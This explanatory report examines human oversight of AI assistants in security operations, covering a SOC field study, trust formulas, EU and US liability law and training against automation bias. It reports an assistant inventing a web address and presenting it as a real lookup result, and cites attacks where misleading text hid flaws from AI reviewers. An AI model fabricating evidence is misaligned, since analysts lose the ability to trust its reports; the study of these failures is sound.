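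The screenshots let analysts check a claim without redoing the work, which the used-car and explanation research also suggests is important. But a screenshot proves only that a service gave a certain answer, not that the answer was right or that the Companion had looked everywhere it should.

Analysts used some or all of the Companion's text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

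| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analysts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 benign, 12 uncertain, 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 benign, 1 uncertain, 22 malicious |

Many of the disagreements came from analysts' local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign concerned one service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using it looks suspicious on a company network but is ordinary where students run their own devices.

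The researchers considered only one of the seven direct disagreements a clear error by the Companion. In that case, an alert had cited a known piece of malware as background information, and the Companion reported it as though it were on the machine. In a separate case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The draft did not distinguish the invented address from a real result, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the address had come from.

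Banstola and colleagues see these corrections as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. But analysts made 34 verdicts less alarming and only two more alarming, and they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those benign verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are benign. However, the researchers had no independent check of accuracy, so an attack that both the Companion and the analyst took for harmless traffic would not appear in the results. The study is good evidence that these analysts caught errors of commission, but it does not show how many errors of omission they made.

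In 26 reports, analysts also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. They often had good reason to be more confident, but anyone reading the report after a breach would not know that the Companion had expressed doubt.

The evidence that the assistant saves time is weaker than the estimated saving of 30–50% suggests. Two of the three main users had median times of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes per alert, compared with their own estimates of 10–20 and about 15 minutes by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than their own estimate of eight minutes for a routine alert. Nobody timed the manual work, and the researchers were evaluating their own software.

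Perhaps more importantly, the researchers warn that trust might change if a SOC officially adopted a system like the Companion. Management had not formally approved the Companion, so analysts used it at their own risk, and the researchers expected this to make them careful. Even without approval, one analyst said near the end of the trial, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If the system were approved, an analyst could reasonably assume that someone else had tested it, just as readers of the false ship report may have assumed that someone else had checked its contents.

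Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions, including when it should abandon a line of inquiry. They left the typical draft almost unchanged when it followed their own instructions (median similarity of 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions). The drafts may have been better, or just more familiar. Either way, if an analyst tells the software to stop looking where she would have stopped, its report will have the same gaps as hers.

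### Trust as a weighted sum

Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate how much freedom an AI assistant should have. They define trust, *T*, as

*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

where *E* is how well the system explains itself, *P* its past performance and *U* its uncertainty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. Adding the three together means that good explanations can make up for poor results. With equal weights, a fluent, confident tool with scores of 0.9 for explanation, 0.3 for performance and 0.1 for uncertainty gets a trust score of 0.70. A much more accurate tool with scores of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.2 gets only 0.65. A minimum performance score for each task would prevent this.

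The formula also doesn't distinguish how much analysts trust a system from how much they should. Mohsin and colleagues describe *T* as the analyst's confidence, but calculate it from the system's properties. Checking whether trust is calibrated requires measuring both levels of trust and comparing them.

A second formula gives the system's autonomy, *A*, from trust, the task's complexity, *C*, and its risk, *R*:

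*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ can each lie between 0 and 1. If trust is perfect, the system gets full autonomy however dangerous the task is. If complexity, risk and both weights are 1 and trust is 0.2, autonomy comes out at −0.6, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The formulas are therefore more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a way to set permissions.

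The researchers illustrated the framework with an assistant called CyberAlly, which they used in exercises on a simulated port where one team attacked and another defended. They report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first and gave the assistant more freedom as its results proved accurate.

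This did not validate the formulas, because Mohsin and colleagues report neither the weights nor any measured trust scores, and a faster response does not show that analysts trusted the assistant the right amount. The assistant had also learned from earlier exercises in the same series, which probably made its task easier than it would be on an unfamiliar network. A proper test would calculate *T* for each type of alert and check whether it predicted how often the assistant was right about later alerts of that type.

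### Assistants that rely on other tools

An AI assistant's evidence often comes from other software, and the assistant may be too ready to accept it when that software wrongly indicates that something is safe. Liu and Gao found this problem in AI auditors that received notes from a code scanner. Even accurate notes raised the auditors' accuracy by only about two percentage points.

In a pilot test, a model examined 30 pairs of programs, each with one version containing a security flaw and one repaired version. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers presented the notes as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it declared more programs safe after working through the list. Adding a checklist to an assistant's instructions may therefore make its reports look more thorough while making them less accurate.

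Attackers can exploit this tendency. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and others in which misleading descriptions attached to code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers. A SOC assistant also reads text that an intruder may have written, such as file names and web addresses. The Companion made its malware mistake without an attacker's involvement, because the misleading text was part of a legitimate alert.

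If a SOC assistant recommends closing an alert because a reputation service found nothing wrong with an IP address, the analyst should ask how much data the service could have on that address. An attacker may have rented the server that morning, too recently for the service to have recorded any abuse.

### What a manager can measure

A manager can start with the override rate, the share of the assistant's verdicts that analysts change. In the university SOC it was 36 out of 108, or 33%. The overall rate is hard to interpret, because a fall could mean the assistant has improved or analysts have stopped reading its reports. Separate rates for each type of verdict are more informative. The university's analysts changed 28 of 40 uncertain verdicts and 8 of 30 malicious ones, but none of the 38 benign ones, so a manager should look at the benign ones first.

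A second analyst could check whether the changes were right by judging a sample of alerts without seeing either earlier verdict. The SOC would have to keep the assistant's original drafts. Those records could matter to a CISO who later has to defend a decision in court, but in the university trial only the researchers could see the Companion's logs.

Audits of closed alerts look for attacks that everyone missed. They work well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones. In the 10,000-alert example, an auditor who checked 100 of the 9,781 unflagged alerts at random would have about a 1% chance of finding that day's missed intrusion. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed intrusion, the SOC would need to audit about 29,300 unflagged alerts, which would take 293 days at 100 a day. Auditors can do better by concentrating on alerts just below the threshold, types of alert the assistant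 has misjudged before, and cases that analysts closed without opening the evidence. They should also keep a small random sample, because a targeted audit finds only the kinds of mistake that people already suspect.

Planted test cases give results much sooner, because the manager knows the right verdict in advance. The test team could copy the traces of a known attack into the queue and see whether the assistant flags it. The team could also attach a false benign verdict to a planted attack and see whether any analyst objects. This measures the errors of omission that the field study could not detect. If analysts catch 40 of 50 of these attacks, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Testing junior analysts separately would also show whether they are still learning to investigate without the assistant.

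The planted cases must use realistic devices and user names and arrive at ordinary times. Otherwise analysts will learn to recognise the tests, and their scores will be a poor measure of how they handle real attacks. The team also has to stop any automatic response to a planted alert, so that a test does not disconnect a server that people are using.

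## Legal responsibility of boards and security chiefs for AI-assisted cyber defence

If an AI assistant closes an alert about a real attack, a regulator or court may ask who approved the assistant, who tested it and who should have checked its verdicts. In the European Union, boards have a legal duty to oversee cybersecurity, but the EU's detailed rules on human oversight of AI mostly do not cover security software. In the United States, the two best-known cases against security chiefs were about what they told investors and regulators. Neither case was about AI, but both show what can make a security chief personally liable.

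### What NIS2 requires of boards

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, sets minimum cybersecurity rules for medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors such as energy. It classes them as "essential" or "important" entities by sector and size. A large electricity distributor would normally be essential.

Article 20 (European Union, 2022) requires each organisation's management body, usually its board, to approve the cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must also take training so that they can identify risks and judge how well the organisation manages them. Employees must get basic cybersecurity training, but governments need only encourage organisations to offer them the fuller training that directors receive.

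National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. That article requires security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", given the state of the art, their cost, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The measures include incident handling, supplier security, and policies for assessing whether the measures work. The article does not mention AI, but an AI triage tool is part of how a SOC handles incidents, and its vendor is a supplier.

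A missed attack is therefore not automatically a breach of legal duty. A company might have complied even if a real attack got through, as long as it regularly planted test attacks, knew how many its tool missed and had people check for the ones the tool would miss. If it never tested the tool, it might be in breach before any attack happened.

NIS2 introduces personal accountability for members of management bodies (DLA Piper, 2025), but it lets each country decide what liability means. In Germany, for example, directors who neglect their duties under the directive owe compensation to their own company under company law. A customer who lost power could not sue them under that rule.

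### Reporting deadlines and sanctions

An organisation must report an incident if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. It has to send the authorities:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
- a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of how serious it is
- a final report within a month of the notification, including the likely type of threat or root cause

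The articles on reporting do not specify whether an organisation becomes aware of an attack when its software records it or when a person understands the record. The second reading is more natural, but it gives a company with a poor AI filter more time to report than a company with a good one. A regulator might not allow that extra time if the software had raised a clear alarm that nobody read for two days. Reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

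Regulators can inspect an essential entity, order an audit, issue binding instructions or appoint an officer to monitor it. National law must also provide for fines, which the company pays rather than its managers. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. A distributor with a turnover of €1.5 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, or more if its country has set a higher limit.

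The harshest sanction on an individual is a temporary ban from managing the organisation. It can be imposed only at essential entities outside the public administration, and only after milder measures have failed and the organisation has missed a further deadline. It ends when the organisation does what the regulator required. The ban applies to chief executives and legal representatives, so it does not cover most CISOs. A chief executive could face a ban for repeatedly ignoring orders to test the company's tools, but not for one missed alert.

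A directive takes effect through national laws, and most member states missed the deadline of 17 October 2024 for adopting them. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 for failing to notify it that they had fully written the directive into national law. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. A government that has not passed its law cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, so a director's legal exposure has depended on where the company is established.

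### What the AI Act requires of people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies without national implementing laws. Parliament and the member states amended it this year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work.

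| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Support AI literacy among staff | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
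| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The same dates as Article 14 |

The dates come from National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, which notes that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing their substance.

Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limitations, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about automation bias and still have no means of checking an answer. Article 14 also does not require anything like the rewards and feedback that helped people in the Wharton experiments.

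The wording also suits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because it covers relying too much on a system's output, and a system that overlooks an attack may produce no output. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, where it usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this second check for AI that protects an electricity grid.

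Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an analyst who can spot an error may not have permission to overrule the software. Support could include enough time to check its output. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

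The Omnibus weakened Article 4. The original required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures only "to support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new text also commits the Commission to publishing practical examples of how to comply. Under the new wording, a company could offer a course and still comply even if its analysts finished it unable to recognise a wrong verdict from an AI tool. The old duty was also vague, however, and no employer can guarantee what an employee will learn.

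### Whether security software counts as high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, so a CISO must first determine whether the SOC's tools are high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI used in critical infrastructure, including electricity supply, as high-risk only if it is intended as a "safety component". Under recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

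The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the recital. They give the example of a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, detects suspicious traffic and alerts security staff. The tool is solely for cybersecurity and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, confirms that the draft lists this tool as not high-risk.

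There is a reasonable argument against the exemption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. An intrusion detector that misses an attack on a grid could contribute to a blackout that endangers hospital patients. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, and the draft guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. It would probably give weight to such a specific recital, but a company should not treat the exemption as certain.

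The exemption is also easy to lose. The draft classes AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns. In another of the draft's examples, AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check "lacks a direct safety function". Many security products already read several kinds of data. If a distributor connected its intrusion detector to the control room so that the tool also advised on disconnecting lines, it could no longer claim that the tool was solely for cybersecurity. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier.

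According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends partly on how its provider presents it in contracts, instructions and advertising. Promising customers that a security product will "keep the lights on" may therefore bring it closer to the high-risk category than its engineers intended.

McCann FitzGerald explains that the infrastructure category covers only organisations their government has designated as critical entities, so the same software could be high-risk at one distributor but not at a smaller one nearby. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI built into a regulated product can be high-risk under other rules, and Open Legal Blog Archive's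 *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the draft specifically includes cybersecurity AI as a possible case.

Of these three articles, only Article 4 applies to most SOCs, and the Omnibus weakened it. NIS2 is the law with real force over an AI triage tool, but it was not written with AI verdicts in mind.

### What the national security exclusion removes

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Article 14 would not apply to a European counterpart of the Maven targeting software, and the officers using it would have no right to AI literacy measures under Article 4. A bank, by contrast, must support AI literacy among the analysts who sort its alerts.

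The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a defence ministry also used its chatbot to screen job applicants for civilian posts, the Act could apply to that use. The electricity distributor cannot rely on the exclusion just because it supplies an army base, since its security software also protects ordinary customers.

NIS2 has a similar gap. It excludes public bodies that work mainly in national security, defence, public security or law enforcement, and lets governments exempt some private organisations from certain duties for their work in those areas. Its recitals urge governments to hold the excluded bodies to equivalent standards, but the directive gives nobody the power to enforce this. Military officers can still be punished for an unlawful strike under command responsibility and the laws of war, but neither requires anyone to design software to guard against automation bias.

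### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company that makes software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and about 18,000 customers received it before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought a civil case against SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. The SEC sought financial penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

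The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, had misled investors about security from 2018 onwards. A statement on the company's website described strong password rules and controls on who could access its systems. According to the complaint, Brown had presented slides internally warning that the state of security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". The SEC also claimed that the company's weak cybersecurity broke a law requiring adequate internal accounting controls.

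In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He held that accounting controls mean financial controls, not passwords and firewalls. He allowed the fraud claims about the website statement to go ahead against both Brown and the company. Those claims never reached trial because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again.

The ruling also considered SolarWinds' system for scoring incidents, which sent serious ones to senior managers. Before the company discovered the main attack, staff scored two related incidents too low, and the SEC argued that this showed the system was defective. The judge disagreed, because two misjudged incidents did not show that the system was badly designed. The same reasoning could protect a company whose AI tool wrongly closed an alert, provided that the company had designed and tested its procedures sensibly. The ruling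 is one trial judge's interpretation of American securities law, so other courts do not have to follow it.

A company's claims about its AI could create the same problem as the website statement. If the company tells investors that human analysts review every alert, but its software closes most alerts without human review, its records will show that the claim is false. The CISO should check such claims before publication, since she knows what the software does and may have approved the wording.

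### The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan

Joseph Sullivan was chief security officer at Uber in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had taken its data, including records on 57 million users and drivers. Ten days before, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach.

He did not tell the FTC. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive, and dismissed him.

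A federal jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime committed by someone else). Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting the argument that the agreements with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access.

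Sullivan was convicted of hiding the breach, not of failing to prevent it. A CISO who discovers that her AI tool closed the decisive alert therefore faces far less legal risk from the tool's mistake than from deleting its logs or knowingly giving a regulator a false account. Any decision to treat an incident as minor should involve lawyers and be justified in writing, particularly while an investigation is open.

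The case also shows that blame can fall unevenly. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement in which it admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, although Sullivan had told him about the hackers. Sullivan had too much control over what happened to be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, but he was the only Uber executive convicted over a decision that others knew about.

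### An intrusion at an electricity distributor

Suppose an EU electricity distributor with a turnover of €1.5 billion uses an AI tool, solely for cybersecurity, that closes alerts it rates as harmless. At 2 a.m. on 1 March, a contractor's account logs in from an unfamiliar country to a server connected to the grid's control network. The tool classifies the login as business travel and closes the alert. The night analyst is supposed to review every closed alert, but there are 300 per shift, which at two minutes each would take ten hours of an eight-hour shift. On 10 March, the intruders switch off several substations, and 40,000 homes lose power for six hours. By 9 a.m., the security operations centre has established that it was an attack.

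If the company became aware of the incident at that moment, it must send its early warning by 9 a.m. on 11 March, its notification by 9 a.m. on 13 March and its final report by 13 April at the latest. If a regulator decided that the tool's record of the login counted as awareness, the early warning was due on 2 March and the company missed the deadline by more than a week. The final report must describe the incident in detail and give its likely cause. The company could name a stolen password as the cause and might argue that it need not mention the AI's verdict, so regulators who want to know how often AI contributes to such failures would have to ask.

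Directors would have to show that they approved and oversaw the company's security measures. Minutes recording only that the tool would save €2 million a year would be poor evidence of this. It would be much better if the minutes showed that directors had asked how many planted attacks the tool had closed, and had then paid for an extra analyst. The 300 alerts are a serious problem for the board, because anyone could have worked out that the review was impossible. If the directors knew this, or would have learned it by asking, the regulator has a good argument that the measures were not appropriate, and the company could be fined up to €30 million. National law determines whether the directors themselves have to pay anything.

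The NIS2 articles on governance and enforcement do not mention CISOs. Unless a CISO sits on the management body or has authority to represent or control the company, her duties come mainly from her employment contract. Her greatest risk is dismissal, since many European countries limit what an employer can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake. She is best protected if she told the board in writing that the review could not be done in the time available. Her position is weakest if she reported that a person checked every closed alert, because she would have misled the directors and perhaps the regulator. If the company's shares traded in the United States, making the same claim publicly could also raise the issue at the centre of the SolarWinds case.

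The analyst is the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone. The log will show that he did not open the alert, and a disciplinary panel might consider nothing else. But he could not have reviewed all 300 alerts, and NIS2 gives him no duty to the regulator. The panel should ask which alerts he did review and whether he had instructions on how to choose. If he marked all 300 as reviewed without opening them, he gave his managers false information and deserves some of the blame.

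**The vendor.** The tool is probably not high-risk, so its provider has few duties under the AI Act. The distributor's claim would rest on the contract. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If the tool costs €400,000 a year and the attack costs the distributor €6 million, such a cap would limit it to recovering less than 7% of its losses, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. It might recover nothing, because sellers rarely promise that a product will detect every attack. Courts in many European countries refuse to enforce such caps if the seller acted deliberately, and often if it was grossly negligent, but one wrong verdict from the tool would not prove either.

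A liability cap in the contract also does not bind the distributor's customers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury or for damage to private property caused by a defective product, and no contract can remove that right. A customer whose medical equipment failed in the blackout would still have to prove that the tool was defective, which could be hard because no security product catches every attack.

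The distributor has more bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for a higher liability cap, the tool's detection rate in independent tests, warning before each model update, and access to the logs behind every verdict. A large vendor may refuse. But NIS2 requires organisations to consider the quality of their suppliers' products and security practices, so a board that bought the tool after a refusal would need to explain why.

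If the tool had also advised the control room on shutting down lines, Article 26 could apply from December 2027. The distributor would then have to give the staff overseeing the tool the necessary support, and it would struggle to show that it had done so when they had ten hours of work in an eight-hour shift. It would also have to keep the logs for at least six months. This requirement could make a great difference in other cases, because intruders sometimes stay hidden in a network for longer than a company normally keeps its records.

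### Arguments for and against personal liability

A fine on a company may not affect the people who made the decision. Shareholders bear it, or customers do if a utility can recover the cost through its prices, and the directors may have left by the time the company is fined. Personal liability falls on the people who set the budget and decided how many analysts to employ. It can also help a CISO who has been asking for staff, because directors who could be liable have a reason to listen. Thompson's argument about foreseeable mistakes also supports personal liability for directors, because the argument applies to them as much as to the CISO.

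Liability can also make people too cautious. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, a CISO whose company loses 1,000 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm should leave the unflagged alerts closed. If fear for her career makes a miss feel ten times worse, under the cost rule she should investigate them all, which would take far more analysts than she has. In practice she would probably make analysts sign for every alert they close. This would protect her formally and shift the blame to them, but it would catch few attacks.

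Another objection is that fear of liability discourages honesty. The SEC's complaint quoted internal warnings as evidence against SolarWinds and Brown, and a security chief who read it might put fewer warnings in writing. Directors would then know less about the weaknesses they are supposed to oversee. Qualified people may also refuse the job, especially at companies where the CISO is responsible for security but does not control the budget. Regulators also judge with hindsight. A closed alert that was one of 300 on the night of a blackout looks obviously important afterwards.

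These objections are much stronger against liability for a bad outcome than against liability for a bad process. NIS2 mostly imposes liability for process, since it ties the board's liability to whether the organisation took appropriate measures. Directors can control whether someone tests the tool and whether analysts have time to check it, but not whether a particular alert gets through. Liability for lying to a regulator is even easier to defend, because honesty is entirely within a person's control.

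Many of the national laws are new, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of being sued makes boards supervise AI better. Incentives alone may achieve little, just as payments achieved little in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. Directors who fear being sued but cannot interpret a detection rate are likely to hire consultants and collect certificates. They need to understand the tool well enough to ask how it fails, and someone in the company must be free to give them an unwelcome answer.

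## Training experiments with national security staff

Directors, officers and analysts can take courses on how AI advice fails, but attendance does not show that their judgement has improved. Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with civilians, but could not isolate the effect of training because that requires an experiment that assigns training at random. Few such experiments have involved national security staff, and the largest did not involve AI. Most of the evidence on training people to use automated advice comes from students.

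### How researchers measure overconfidence

Overconfidence here means being more certain of judgements than their accuracy justifies. A single judgement cannot reveal it, because a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may just have been unlucky. Researchers therefore collect many judgements, group them by stated probability and count how often the judgements in each group were right.

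Suppose an official says that each of 20 statements is 90% likely to be true, and 12 of them (60%) are. If she were well calibrated, about 18 would have been true, so she was 30 percentage points too confident. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Each of her 12 true statements scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the eight false ones scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If she had claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time, she would have scored 0.25.

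In general, someone who states probability *p* for statements that are true with frequency *q* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the penalty for poor calibration. In the example it is 0.09, which outweighs the benefit of the official's knowledge. If she had said 60%, she would have scored 0.24 with the same knowledge.

### The confidence of 1,894 officials

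In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) applied this method to 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

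When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Using words instead of numbers did not help, since 32% of the statements that officials called "almost certain" were false.

The officials were also too ready to believe what a question suggested. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

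People answering a survey judge quickly, and they may judge differently when a decision depends on the answer. The measured overconfidence also depends on the questions, because even careful people misjudge surprising facts. The best check is a comparison with 775 online workers, who took the same survey as one War College class and were roughly as overconfident as the officials. But Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that were systematically underconfident. Analysts there had more time and wrote for demanding readers. Telling such a unit to be less certain would make its forecasts worse.

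### A two-minute lesson

Before some of the surveys, randomly selected officials received a short explanation of how earlier participants had done. They saw a graph comparing the earlier participants' stated probabilities with the outcomes, and read that almost all of those participants would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. The 689 officials who received the explanation spent an average of two minutes on it. They then had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not.

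Two minutes of reading improved the officials' scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for such a short lesson. Greater caution explained 91% of the improvement, so the officials had mostly learned to state lower probabilities rather than to tell true statements from false ones. Even after the lesson, their average score was worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%.

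Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because each official took only one survey and began it straight after the lesson. Friedman distinguishes training with lasting effects from a reminder that briefly makes people more cautious. He cites two longer courses that also improved judgement. One was an hour of online training, assigned at random in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting by members of the public. The other was a set of six videos for intelligence analysts. He reports that some of the Project's training had durable effects.

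### What the lesson could mean for AI advice

The officials had no adviser, human or artificial, so any effect on how they use AI is an inference. The most plausible effect is that overconfident people reject good advice. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a neighbour's troops are on exercise, but a system that is right 80% of the time reports preparations for an attack. Assume that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and that she and the system make mistakes independently. If she is right 90% of the time, she should keep her view, because she will be right in 69% of such disagreements. If she is right only 57% of the time, as the officials were when they said they were 90% sure, she will be right in 25% of them and should follow the system.

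Teaching officials to be more cautious could therefore reduce algorithm aversion. It could also increase automation bias if they learned to doubt themselves but not the software. In the aircraft experiment, people who had done badly during practice changed their answers more often, whether or not the advice was right. Friedman recommends discounting other people's certainty as well as one's own, but nobody has tested whether officials would also discount a chatbot's.

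The tendency to believe what a question suggests is probably easier to counter. Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts asked whether the tubes were for enriching uranium and concluded that they were, but Iraq was using them for rockets. Friedman advises dividing the probability among several explanations. An analyst who had asked a chatbot to do this for the Chinese ship's cargo would at least have had other possibilities to check.

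### An experiment on military cyber-intelligence

A doctoral dissertation on the open archive Zenodo is much closer to the work of security staff. In its experiment, 156 participants assessed AI-supported intelligence from intercepted signals, imagery and public sources. A control group worked without special help. The other participants used one of three methods: challenging the AI's conclusion through adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, or using aids for reasoning about probability.

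Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points (1.30 standard deviations) over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. The choice of method accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy that remained after setting aside the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.19).

That would be an unusually large effect, about five times that of Friedman's lesson in standard deviations. Early experiments with small groups often produce effects that shrink when others repeat them, and nobody appears to have repeated this one. Zenodo does not require peer review. The abstract does not specify whether the participants were serving analysts or whether anyone tested them again later. It also gives only overall accuracy, so the gain could have come from rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both.

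The dissertation also reports 50 exercises with simulated attackers, in which analysts alone detected 46.3% of attacks, AI alone 38.5%, and the two together 71.3%. If analysts and AI noticed attacks independently, at least one of them would notice about 67%. The combined rate was higher, which is possible if each is good at catching what the other misses. But studies usually find that human-AI teams do worse than the better of the two alone. An intelligence service or SOC could reasonably try adversarial questioning, which costs little, but should measure the results itself before making it compulsory.

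### Teaching people about automation bias

Older research on simulated flying separates errors of commission from errors of omission. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to act, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right.

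In one experiment with 80 students, those with an aid that announced events missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without an aid. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. It tested four possible remedies: an order to verify every instruction, a lesson about both kinds of error, the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen, and a second crew member. Only the lesson had a significant effect.

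| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Participants learned that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Participants learned that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Participants learned about automation bias and that they must verify | 2.59 |

The lesson reduced errors of commission by about a third, but the group that received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same findings in an aviation psychology journal.

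The difference between the errors makes sense because seeing a wrong instruction can remind people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when an instruction is missing. The failure of the "Verify" label also suggests that adding "check this result" to every AI verdict would do little for a SOC, because analysts would soon stop noticing it.

### Practice with a system that fails

Another kind of training lets people experience the failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it worked perfectly.

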